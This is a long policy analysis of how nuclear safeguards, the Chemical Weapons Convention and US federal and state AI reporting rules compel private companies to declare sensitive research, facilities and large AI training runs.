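British law requires private nuclear researchers to identify themselves. *Additional Protocol with the IAEA*, a public Q&A page from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), explains that the government may not know of everyone who has relevant information. *The Nuclear Safeguards (Notification) Regulations 2004* therefore require anyone who did such research during a calendar year to notify ONR by the following 15 January. The notice gives the researcher's name and address, each activity, and the address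 of each place where it happened. Researchers must report any change in these details within 14 days.

ONR then writes to ask for a description of each project. It shows existing declarants what they reported before and asks for annual updates by the end of February. ONR then has almost eleven weeks to check the entries, ask questions and send a single British declaration to the IAEA by 15 May. If ONR already has a researcher's correct details, it can write to confirm them, and the researcher does not have to submit the same notice every January.

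The *Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000* supports this system by letting ONR serve a notice demanding information from any person, if it has reasonable cause to believe the information is needed for the British declaration. ONR could therefore demand it from a supplier, a customer or a former employee as well as the company itself. People can't refuse on the grounds that they owe a duty of confidentiality, and the Act also protects those who breach such a duty by volunteering information. Anyone who receives a notice must keep the records needed to answer it.

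Ignoring a notice or breaking the notification rules without a reasonable excuse is an offence. A magistrate can issue a search warrant if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that evidence of an offence is on the premises. ONR's officers may then enter by force if necessary, inspect computer records, seize documents and take samples. The duty to notify is therefore useful even when a company ignores it, because failing to notify is an offence and can justify a search.

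The usual penalty is a fine, with no fixed maximum in the higher courts. A person who knowingly or recklessly gives false or misleading information can go to prison for up to two years. Directors and managers are personally liable if the company commits an offence with their consent or through their neglect. A company with a project to hide therefore takes a smaller legal risk by staying silent than by lying. Officials also have to suspect something before they can use most of their powers.

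The British system still goes well beyond requesting voluntary replies by letter. A government with these powers could not excuse a missing entry by claiming it had no legal means to ask.

### United States law

The United States accepted the model Protocol's text and added a right to exclude information of national security significance, according to *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, a paper from three US national laboratories (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, 2017). The United States committed to declaring civilian activities. Unlike the British commitment, this one does not depend on a link to a country without nuclear weapons, so Central Laser Research would have to report even if it were purely domestic, unless the security exclusion applied.

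The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Department of Commerce, collects most reports from private industry. *Reporting requirements*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the duties. A researcher who works on enrichment, reprocessing or the relevant waste processing, without nuclear material or state involvement, completes Form AP-4. If the state is involved, the researcher completes Form AP-3, which covers a wider range of subjects. Both forms are compulsory and due by 31 January, so a researcher who is unsure whether the state is involved must still choose a form and report.

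After the first report, a researcher sends an annual update or a short form confirming that nothing has changed. A researcher who stops the work must report that too. The owner, the operator or a senior manager is responsible for the reports, according to the rules as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile. BIS also sometimes requests information to check that people have complied.

BIS's *U.S. Additional Protocol* page directs companies licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to the Commission's own rules. Most companies that report under the BIS rules may therefore never have dealt with a nuclear regulator. Germany was worried about this kind of company in the 1990s.

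Under the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act of 2006, a person who wilfully fails to report faces a civil penalty, originally up to $25,000 for each violation, and can also go to prison for up to five years. The British Act does not allow a prison sentence for wilfully failing to report. Before IAEA inspectors visit, officials ask the owner or operator for consent, and if it is refused they can apply to a judge for an administrative search warrant.

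### Australia's permit system

Australia has no nuclear weapons and in 1997 became the first country to bring an Additional Protocol into force. It collects declarations from private researchers mainly through permits. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation (Safeguards) Act 1987, a person needs a permit to possess nuclear material, some specialised equipment, or unpublished technical information about enrichment or reprocessing. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office oversees permit holders, and a permit may require them to keep records, make reports and admit inspectors. Possession without a permit is a crime that can lead to prison.

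A private company developing an enrichment process will almost certainly produce technical information of this kind. The regulator will therefore probably hear about the company earlier than the British or American authorities would, since they may not hear until the January after the work begins. Silex Systems, a Sydney company that has developed a laser enrichment process, works under this regime.

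The permits also affect which duty Australia owes the IAEA. If a permit counts as licensing, much of the country's private enrichment research falls under the firm duty, leaving little for the best-effort clause to cover. Australia could argue that a permit to hold information does not specifically authorise a research project. The distinction would make little practical difference to the IAEA as long as Australia declared the project under one article or the other.

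### Questions, visits and refusals

Article 2.c lets the IAEA ask the government to explain or expand an entry, and the agency routinely does. The model Protocol sets no deadline for the answer, though the agency states how urgent each request is. In the United States, a company has 15 days to respond after BIS forwards the question.

The IAEA can also ask about places that no one has declared, under Article 2.b.(ii), the other best-effort item. In an example in the guidelines, it asks Ruritania about buildings on a road near a nuclear site. Ruritania replies about five weeks later that a private company, ARGO Precision Machining, makes machine tools in one of them. Answering such a question is easier than finding private research, because the IAEA has already identified the location and the government only has to find out who is there and what they do.

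If the answers do not resolve the question, the IAEA can ask to visit. It normally has to let the government explain first, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The standard notice period is at least 24 hours. At a private laboratory that the government has declared, inspectors may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine relevant production and shipping records.

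In Britain, ONR contacts the company when the notice arrives and asks whether it needs to protect anything. The company appoints a guide, and the visit begins with a meeting to agree on practical matters such as cameras and sampling. ONR staff may join the visit. The company can ask for managed access, which limits what inspectors see in order to protect commercial secrets, safety or information that might help someone build a weapon. ARGO, for example, would want to cover some of its machines. But inspectors must still be able to resolve the question they came about.

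British law gives IAEA inspectors a right of entry for these visits, makes it an offence to obstruct them deliberately, and allows the police to use reasonable force to help them. Other governments may not be able to guarantee access. In the United States, for instance, a company could refuse consent and a judge could refuse a warrant. Under Article 5 of the Protocol, a state that cannot provide access to a declared private laboratory must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA "without delay, through other means".

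The treaty does not list these other means. A government might hand over the company's records, arrange a meeting with its engineers or offer a video tour. None of these is quite as good as a visit, because the company has more control over what the inspectors learn. The government would also need some power over the company to obtain records or interviews. A state that could neither compel an answer nor arrange a visit would be relying on a best effort at both stages, and the IAEA might learn very little.

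An undeclared laboratory is harder still to inspect, because the IAEA's ordinary right to visit private research sites covers only locations that the government has identified in its declaration. Elsewhere, the IAEA can request access to take environmental samples. These mainly reveal traces of nuclear material, and a laboratory that has tested lasers or empty centrifuges without uranium may leave none. If the samples do not resolve the question, inspectors may look around and use radiation detectors, but they need the state's agreement for anything further.

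### How complete the declarations are

Outsiders can hardly judge how much private research governments miss. The IAEA must protect confidential information, and in Britain it is an offence to disclose what a business has reported, with limited exceptions. Even someone who could read every declaration would need a separate list of private projects to check them against. The IAEA reports that nearly all the states that submitted declarations before 2004 followed its guidelines, but this shows only that they used the recommended format.

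Kovacic and colleagues write that identifying everything it must declare is one of a country's most daunting tasks, and that a government may not know about a university laboratory or a private manufacturer. The US National Nuclear Security Administration, which helps other countries with their declarations, found that many needed advice on identifying relevant activities. This suggests that some early declarations were incomplete, though it does not show how many projects were missing or how many of those were private.

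The agency teaches governments to search public sources in five steps. Officials first list the organisations that might do relevant work, including universities and hospitals. They choose sources, such as company websites, local news and research journals, and write search terms for them. They decide who will search and how often, for example weekly for news and yearly for scientific papers. Finally, they plan how to contact the organisations they find and how to store the results.

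A separate program takes officials through yes-or-no questions about each activity to determine whether it is likely to be declarable. Kovacic and colleagues recommend that governments also record their reasons when they decide something is not declarable. The Protocol does not require a government to describe its search, so such a record could help it show that it had made a reasonable effort.

The method is cheap and requires no power over private companies. It should work well for researchers who publish, advertise or apply for patents, many of whom may not know they have to report. It is much less likely to find a company that keeps its work secret. Kovacic and colleagues do not report how many new projects the searches found, so their paper does not show how much the method improves a declaration.

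International projects are easier to check. ONR points out that if the partner's country also has an Additional Protocol, that country should report the joint work too. The IAEA can then compare the two declarations and ask about any project that appears in only one. Central Laser Research, as the IAEA describes it, has no foreign partner, so if Ruritania had missed the company, no other country's research declaration would have revealed the mistake.

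## The Chemical Weapons Convention and private chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It took effect in April 1997, a few weeks before the IAEA's board approved the model Additional Protocol. Like the Protocol, it depends on information that private companies hold, but it imposes a firm duty to declare rather than a best-effort one. Under Article VI, each member "shall make annual declarations regarding the relevant chemicals and facilities". The duty is the same whether a plant belongs to the state or to a company.

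The treaty's 193 members submit their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which sends inspectors to check them. Most of the declared plants do only civilian work. They make or use ingredients for medicines, ink, pesticides and fire retardants, and some of those ingredients could also go into a chemical weapon.

### Which plants a government must declare

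The treaty sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by how toxic they are, whether armies have used them and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve and blister agents, which have very few peaceful uses. Factories often make Schedule 3 chemicals in large quantities. A fourth category covers plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals. Each category has a threshold, and a plant below it does not have to be declared.

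The table combines the main thresholds with the plant and inspection figures for 2024 from the annual report of the OPCW (2025).

| Category | Yearly activity that makes a plant declarable | Declarable plants | Open to routine inspection | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Making more than 100 grams | 28 | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Making, processing or consuming more than 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 457 | 229 | 42 |
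| Schedule 3 | Making more than 30 tonnes | 400 | 374 | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Making more than 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 |

More than four fifths of the 5,502 plants are in the last category. These plants may never have handled a scheduled chemical, but governments must declare them because their equipment could make a chemical weapon or its ingredients. A large data centre is similar, since the same chips can run an advertising system or train a frontier model.

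Companies have to work out for themselves whether they are covered. When the United States wrote its rules, one company asked for a complete list of the covered chemicals by registry number. Officials refused, because the schedules name whole families of chemicals and the list would have had at least 25,000 entries. They expected a qualified chemist to be able to tell from the schedules whether a chemical was covered, and offered to answer questions.

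### A plant that crosses the threshold

Suppose an American company makes phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical that is used to make pesticides and flame retardants but can also be used to make nerve agents. In 2025 it makes 25 tonnes and has nothing to declare. A new customer then places a large order, and the company expects to make 40 tonnes in 2026.

Because the company expects to pass 30 tonnes, it must notify the US Department of Commerce before 2026 begins. The government must include the plant in its declaration of planned activities, due at the OPCW by 1 November 2025. After 2026 ends, the company reports what it made, and the government sends this to the OPCW by 31 March 2027. The declaration gives the plant's name, owner and address, the chemical, its purpose and a range for the amount, here 30 to 200 tonnes. It does not describe the production process.

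The plant produces 40 tonnes, so it is in the OPCW's files but exempt from routine inspection. If output rises above 200 tonnes, it joins the 374 Schedule 3 sites that the OPCW can select for inspection. When the OPCW announces an inspection, the American authorities aim to give the owner written notice within six hours. If the owner refuses entry, the Commerce Department can ask a judge for a warrant. Commerce Department staff escort the inspectors, who check that the plant's activities match its declaration.

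A company could avoid all this by making 20 tonnes at each of two sites. An AI developer could likewise stay under a threshold on the size of a computing cluster if it could split its training between several smaller clusters.

### The duty to pass national law

Like the Additional Protocol, the convention binds governments, so a company has to report only if a domestic law requires it. Article VII requires each member to pass a law that prohibits individuals and companies from doing what the treaty forbids states to do, and that sets penalties. The law must also cover the country's citizens abroad, according to the treaty text quoted in a briefing for the Hong Kong Legislative Council. Each member must also have a national authority to deal with the OPCW.

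Countries have applied the convention to private companies in different ways. In Britain, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, companies, universities and individuals that work with certain toxic chemicals must supply information and admit inspectors. India's bill, which Indian Kanoon reproduces, required companies to register and made the national authority responsible for checking that their declarations were accurate and complete.

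Many members have not finished this work. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that by July 2025, 130 of the 193 members had laws covering all the measures the OPCW regards as the minimum, and another 36 had laws covering some of them. The remaining 27 had passed no law or had not told the OPCW of one, and only nine of these answered its latest request for information.

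The minimum is designed for a country without declarable plants. Countries that have such plants need further rules, and the OPCW counted 126 members with at least one of these rules. Since only 80 members have declared a plant, some of the countries without a full law probably have little industry to report. Governments also supply the figures themselves, and some reported less complete laws than in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

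### The late American declarations

The United States ratified the convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. The treaty gives a new member 30 days to send its first declaration on industry. The American declaration was therefore due at the end of May, but it arrived almost three years late.

The government could not send the information because no law obliged companies to provide it. The preamble to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999) gives the official dates. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, eighteen months after ratification. The bureau (now BIS, which also collects the forms on private nuclear research) published a draft rule in July 1999 and the final rule on 30 December. Companies had until 30 March 2000 to file their first declarations and their annual declarations for 1997, 1998 and 1999.

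The United States submitted its main declaration about four months after companies had a legal duty and a form to fill in. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Chemical and biological weapon* says the country was in technical non-compliance until April 2000, when it submitted its declarations for all three schedules. The Arms Control Association had reported a plan to send the Schedule 3 declarations later than the other two. Either way, the submission was incomplete, because officials were still processing information on about 475 plants that made other organic chemicals. The Bureau of Export Administration's press release of 8 May, *U.S. Submits Information for Chemical Weapons Convention; Inspections Begin this Month* (2000), counts 84 sites with the more sensitive chemicals.

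By then the OPCW had inspected more than 300 industrial sites in other countries, including some that belonged to foreign subsidiaries of American companies, but it had not inspected any of the parent companies' plants in the United States.

Nearly all of the delay came before companies had any duty to report. Congress took eighteen months and the executive branch another fourteen; companies then had three months to file. Even in a country with a large and capable administration, a firm treaty duty did not produce the information until domestic law required companies to report it. After that, the system worked as intended. Steve Goldman, the Commerce official in charge, said in 2002 that his office was processing more than 700 declarations a year.

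Because the duty was firm, nobody could dispute that the United States was in breach during the three years of delay. Under a best-effort duty, the government could have cited a bill before Congress and a draft rule as evidence that it was trying to comply.

### How well governments comply

Because every member has the same deadline, the OPCW can publish a list of who met it. Its *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) shows that 88 governments declared plants or other relevant activity for 2023, and 20 of them were late. The number of late governments had ranged from a low of 8 for 2018 to a high of 48 for 2003.

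The OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) gives the latest figures, which are similar. Ninety governments declared activity for 2024, and 21 of them missed the deadline. Kuwait sent its declaration on 30 March 2026, almost a year late. For 2025, 66 governments with something to declare were on time. At least for 2023, the OPCW counted a government as on time if any part of its declaration arrived by the deadline, so the on-time count could include governments that sent other parts late.

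A missing declaration is harder to interpret, because members do not have to report that they have nothing to declare, though some do. Eight governments that had declared activity for 2022 sent nothing for 2023, and the OPCW had to ask them whether they still had anything to report. At the end of 2024, Tonga had still not sent its initial declaration.

Many declarations are incomplete even when they arrive on time. In 108 of the OPCW's 200 industry inspections in 2024, the inspectors recommended adding information to the declaration. Eleven inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and three took place at plants that were not subject to inspection, because the declarations were wrong. None of the 200 left the inspectors uncertain about whether the plant was complying, so most of these faults were presumably clerical.

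How often the OPCW inspects a site depends heavily on the site's category. At the 2024 rate, it would visit a Schedule 1 facility about every two and a half years, a Schedule 2 plant about every five and a half years, and a plant in the largest category about every 32 years. Before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year.

Routine inspections cannot find a plant that a government has left out of its declaration, because the OPCW chooses which sites to visit from those declared. Nuclear safeguards in Iraq had the same weakness. The convention has two partial remedies. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, though none did so in 2024. The OPCW can also compare what exporting and importing countries report about the same trade. For 2023 it compared 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold,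 and the reports differed in 567 cases, or 70 per cent. Some of these differences may be innocent, for example if a shipment left in December and arrived in January. But with so many of them, an error that conceals an undeclared plant would be hard to pick out.

### Why the chemical industry accepted the duty

Chemical companies helped design the system. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, then the main American trade body, advised the negotiators and supported ratification. American companies also opened plants for trial inspections before governments signed the treaty in 1993. Eighteen respondents later commented on the draft American rule. When the first declaration went to The Hague, a senior Commerce Department official credited the industry's cooperation.

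Legitimate companies could also support the ban fairly easily, because they did not sell chemical weapons. Reporting their production took time and money, but it let them show that their business was peaceful.

The treaty's confidentiality annex limits how much a company has to reveal by allowing the OPCW to require only the minimum information it needs for its work. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's rules, if a company only imports or exports Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals, the US government adds the company's figures to a national total and does not send them to the OPCW separately.

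The United States added protections of its own, including a rule that samples from American sites must stay in the country for analysis. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that these were meant to protect business secrets as well as national security. Supporters of the treaty feared that they would weaken confidence in inspections and give other countries an excuse to do the same. The sample rule does weaken confidence, because a foreign government has less reason to trust an analysis done in the country under inspection.

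Companies also had a commercial reason to want their country in the treaty. Members may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members, and since April 2000 they may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with them either. They may export Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members only after obtaining a certificate of how the buyer will use them. A company in a country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers. But the ban covers only a small part of the trade by weight. Members reported transfers of about 9,300 tonnes of Schedule 2 chemicals for 2023, compared with 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals.

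### Which of these conditions apply to AI companies

AI developers also have trade secrets, and the chemical model could protect some of them. A company could report a cluster's location and a range for its computing power without explaining how it trains its models. A useful description of its research would be harder to give without revealing trade secrets, because the method is often what competitors most want to know.

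AI companies would be much easier for governments to find than chemical plants. Governments have declared thousands of chemical plants, whereas a few developers and cloud companies account for most of the AI compute that matters. An AI agreement would therefore have less need for a best-effort duty to excuse governments that could not find the companies.

AI companies, however, would have less reason to consent than chemical companies did. An agreement that limited the training of the most capable models would restrict AI companies' main product, whereas the chemical treaty did not restrict the main products of chemical companies. An agreement that only required reports would be easier to accept, but companies might expect limits to follow.

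Trade restrictions would also work unevenly. If members refused to sell AI chips to countries that stayed out, countries that import chips would face strong pressure to join. The United States would face little, because it has most of the known computing capacity and is home to the leading chip designer. In chemistry, 80 countries have declared plants, so a company that reports knows most of its foreign competitors do too. In AI, that assurance would depend largely on whether both the United States and China took part.

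### How far the convention reaches research

The convention covers research mainly through the amount of chemical involved. If a university laboratory makes 60 grams of a nerve agent in a year to study treatments for poisoning, it is below the 100-gram threshold and the government does not have to declare it. If it makes 120 grams, the government must declare it, even if the university is private. Designing a new nerve agent on a computer produces no chemical, so no threshold would bring the work to the OPCW's attention, even if the chemist is designing a weapon and therefore breaking the ban on development.

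Governments must separately declare establishments whose main purpose is to develop chemical weapons, whatever the quantities. Syria left out four such research facilities and added them only after OPCW experts questioned its account. At the end of 2024, after 20 amendments, the OPCW still did not consider the Syrian declaration accurate and complete. The four facilities were part of a state weapons programme, so the government could not have blamed their omission on a lack of power over private companies.

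Article 2.b.(i) of the Additional Protocol applies to research before any nuclear material is present. Central Laser Research, the IAEA's fictional enrichment company, had to describe its work while it was still adjusting its lasers. A chemical company at the same stage would fall below the schedules' thresholds and have nothing to report. The chemical negotiators could accept a firm duty partly because a company can measure its output in tonnes and an inspector can check its records, whereas an early-stage research project is much harder to define or measure.

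The convention is therefore a better model for declaring data centres than for declaring AI research. A government could have a firm duty to report every cluster above a certain size, and perhaps every training run above a certain amount of computation, because the operator can measure both. But a small team that found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the chips could do much of its work below any such threshold. If others adopted the method, every declared cluster could train far more capable models with no change in the number of chips declared.

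## United States reporting rules for AI developers, 2023–2026

The United States came closest to a national declaration of large AI clusters and training runs between October 2023 and January 2025. President Biden ordered companies to report them, and the Commerce Department sent out a first set of mandatory questions, but President Trump revoked the order before the department finished a permanent rule. As of mid-November 2026, developers report some information to state governments and volunteer other information to the federal government, but no general federal rule requires them to report that they are training a large model.

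### Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110

Section 4.2 of Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), put reporting duties on two groups. Companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models" had to keep the government informed about them. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power.

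Under the order, a dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. It also had to be good at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or be easy to modify so that it would be. A company can't test for these abilities before training a model, so the order also set numerical thresholds. The Commerce Department proposed changes to those thresholds in 2024.

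| What triggers a report | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Training mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Holding a cluster | Capacity of 10^20 operations a second, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits a second | Capacity above 10^20 operations a second, with links faster than 300 gigabits a second |

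A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would reach the training threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs achieve well under the theoretical maximum, so a month would be more realistic. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so a cluster would need roughly 100,000 of these chips to reach the threshold. xAI's Colossus cluster had twice that many chips by March 2025.

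The proposed rule dropped the words limiting a cluster to a single data centre. Under the order, a company with 60,000 H100s at each of two sites could have said that neither site reached the threshold. Under the proposed rule, the two sites could count as one cluster if the link between them was fast enough. This would have partly closed a gap like the one chemical companies can exploit by dividing production between two plants, though a company could still have kept its sites from counting as one cluster by using slower links.

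Section 4.2 also told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model, including one who rented them through a foreign reseller. The order relied on emergency economic powers for this requirement. The cloud companies had no similar duty to report American customers.

### The Defense Production Act's survey power

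Biden imposed the duties on developers under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct and support industry for national defence. Section 705 of the Act allows the president to obtain information from "any person" by "regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including by requiring reports, inspecting records and premises, and taking sworn testimony. The section expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. A person who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but the prison term might worry its managers.

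Presidents had already delegated this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security regularly surveys industries that matter to the military. The bureau had to wait for Congress before it could collect the chemical declarations, but this existing power let it move quickly. It sent a mandatory survey to AI companies on 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order. *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, a briefing by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the bureau collected initial answers from major developers and providers of computing power.

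The bureau sent the survey only to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to, so it would have missed any developer it didn't know about. The permanent rule would have addressed this by requiring companies to come forward themselves, as Britain and the United States already require of private nuclear researchers.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The bureau's plan, published in the Federal Register (2024), would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster it owned in another country. The plan also covered universities and other non-profit bodies. It did not clearly cover a foreign company that trained a model on rented American machines, which helps explain why the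 order dealt with foreign cloud customers separately.

On the 15th of January, April, July and October, each of these persons would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. It would have 14 days to correct an incomplete answer and seven to clarify an unclear one. A company that no longer had anything to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

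A developer that decided in March to start a large training run in August would have had to notify the bureau by 15 April, because that notice covered everything planned until 15 October. If the bureau's questions had arrived on 1 May, the answers would have been due by 31 May, two months before the run began. Under the Additional Protocol, by contrast, the declaration can come more than a year after a project begins. Some runs could still have begun before they were reported under the AI rule. For example, a developer that decided on 20 April and started on 1 May would not have had to report until July.

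The questions had to cover four subjects:

- training under way or planned, and how the company protects it from sophisticated attackers
- who owns and holds the model's weights (the trained parameters, which anyone who copies them can use to run the model) and how the company protects them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make the model do something harmful, and what the company did in response
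- anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability or on national security

An AI developer would have had to disclose much more than the few lines the IAEA receives about a private nuclear project, including test results and security arrangements that competitors and foreign intelligence services would want.

Few companies would have had to report. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 well-resourced technology companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the reports would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time. The bureau expected the number of companies to grow, but it could raise the thresholds as the technology advanced.

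The Act prohibits the government from disclosing what companies report unless the president determines that withholding it would be contrary to the national defence. This protects trade secrets, but it would complicate an international agreement, because the president would have to make that determination, or Congress would have to change the law, before the government could share the reports with an international body.

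### Whether the Act covered AI reporting

Critics argued that Biden had no power to do this under a law about industrial supply. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called parts of the order a significant overreach. It read the Act's definition of "national defense" as narrow and said earlier presidents had used the law for tangible problems with supply chains and production. It argued that using the Act to supervise AI turned a procurement law into a regulatory one.

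Commerce replied in the proposed rule that arms manufacturers already use AI to steer aircraft and filter signals, and that cybersecurity companies use it to detect attacks. In Commerce's view, the government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build the most capable models and whether it should encourage more of them. It needs the safety results because an unreliable model could cause accidents in military equipment, and the security details because an enemy could disable or manipulate a model that the armed forces depend on. The government also has to prepare the defence industry for adversaries who use such models.

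The wording of section 705 helps the government, because it applies to any person and leaves the president to judge what is necessary. It also refers to reports and record-keeping, so a regular report is not obviously outside it. But the information must serve the administration of the Act, and Commerce's case for that is stronger for some information than for the rest. A count of clusters and developers closely resembles an ordinary survey of industrial capacity. The results of tests for self-replication, or for help with biological weapons, are less informative about what industry can supply. Commerce linked them to defence by arguing that they would show where it needed to invest. That reasoning would let it demand regular safety reports from almost any advanced industry.

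A court might well have upheld the requirement to report clusters and struck down some of the questions about models, but Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on this. The Act still draws wider criticism. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have made it a general tool of economic intervention by expanding the meaning of national defence.

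Other critics thought the order too weak. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) noted in *Governing Through the Cloud* that it relied on companies to report on themselves, although they had growing reasons to obscure the results, and included no robust spot checks. They proposed that cloud providers keep records of their customers' computing and verify what the customers report. A provider can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model and how much computation it has used. The provider would need access to the customer's code and data to see what data went into the model or which safety tests the customer ran.

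This would provide an independent check on a company such as Anthropic, which rents most of its hardware. It would be a weaker check on Google, which trains models in its own data centres and would therefore be confirming its own reports. Officials would have to inspect those data centres themselves. The Act already allows them to inspect premises and records, but the proposed rule included no plans for such inspections.

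### The revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The order had lasted less than fifteen months. Commerce had taken comments on its proposed reporting rule until October 2024, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal that November (*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*, 2024). Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version.

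The revocation removed both the instruction to collect the reports and one of the legal authorities that the draft rule cited. The American nuclear and chemical reporting systems are harder to end, because each has its own law, which only Congress can repeal. Using an existing power had saved Biden years at the start, but it also allowed the next president to stop the reporting by signing an order.

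### Whether the power is in force now

The Defense Production Act survived the revocation and is in force until 11 December 2026. Congress has to renew most of it periodically, and has recently done so for a few months at a time. The previous expiry date was 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December, as described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) and the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the bill became law on 2 September. The administration has since relied on the Act, and CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* describes a plan in October to spend $150 million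 under it on fuel production.

The survey power, section 705, would expire with most of the Act. It is not among the few provisions that the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists as continuing regardless. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two lapses in the last 40 years, the second in October and November 2025. During that lapse, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*, agencies could carry out existing priority contracts under the Act but could not issue new ones. Commerce would presumably have had similar trouble issuing a new compulsory survey. If an international declaration fell due during a lapse, the government might have no power to collect the information for it.

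Congress could fix this by passing a House bill that would extend the Act by five years (Congressional Research Service, *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*). But Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) predicts that Congress will be negotiating government funding, the annual defence bill and many other expiring laws around the same December deadline, and another short extension is one of the likely results.

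For now, Commerce could probably survey AI companies again without waiting for Congress, because its general authority to conduct surveys did not come from Biden's order. Repeating the AI survey of January 2024 would mainly require a president who wants it. On 16 November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that Commerce and the Pentagon would survey about 500 manufacturing organisations about obstacles to 3D printing. The article, filed under the Defense Production Act, does not make clear whether the organisations have to answer.

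### State laws

Some states now require reports from the same companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. The law places its heaviest duties on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a summary of their risk assessments. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within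 24 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer.

New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though WXXI News, a public broadcaster, reported in October that developers must register from November 2026. Illinois's SB 315 also covers reporting by frontier developers.

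The California and New York laws are mainly about how companies manage risk. Neither requires a company to list its training runs or disclose the location or size of its clusters. A large developer that publishes a plan under SB 53 reveals that it has crossed the threshold at least once, but not how often, when or on whose machines. Companies send their reports to the states, and California is allowed but not required to pass incident reports on to the federal government.

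### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, has proposed the Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act (S.5061), which would require federal access to frontier models before release. According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a developer would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) the model's weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. The developer would also have to enter the model in a public register kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body.

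The NSA would test the model and offer guidance, but the developer could ignore the guidance and would not need permission to release the model. A developer that refused access would get a warning and seven days to comply. After that, it could be fined at least $100,000 for every day the model remained available without the guidance. That minimum comes to about $37 million a year, which is modest for a $10 billion business but far more than the Defense Production Act's $10,000 fine.

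The bill would leave a large gap in declarations because its duties begin when a company is about to introduce a model into commerce. A company could train a model, use it only for its own research and apparently never register it. The bill also defines a frontier model by what it can do, with no compute threshold. This definition would cover an efficient model trained on few chips, which Biden's order might have missed, but companies and officials could disagree about which models qualify.

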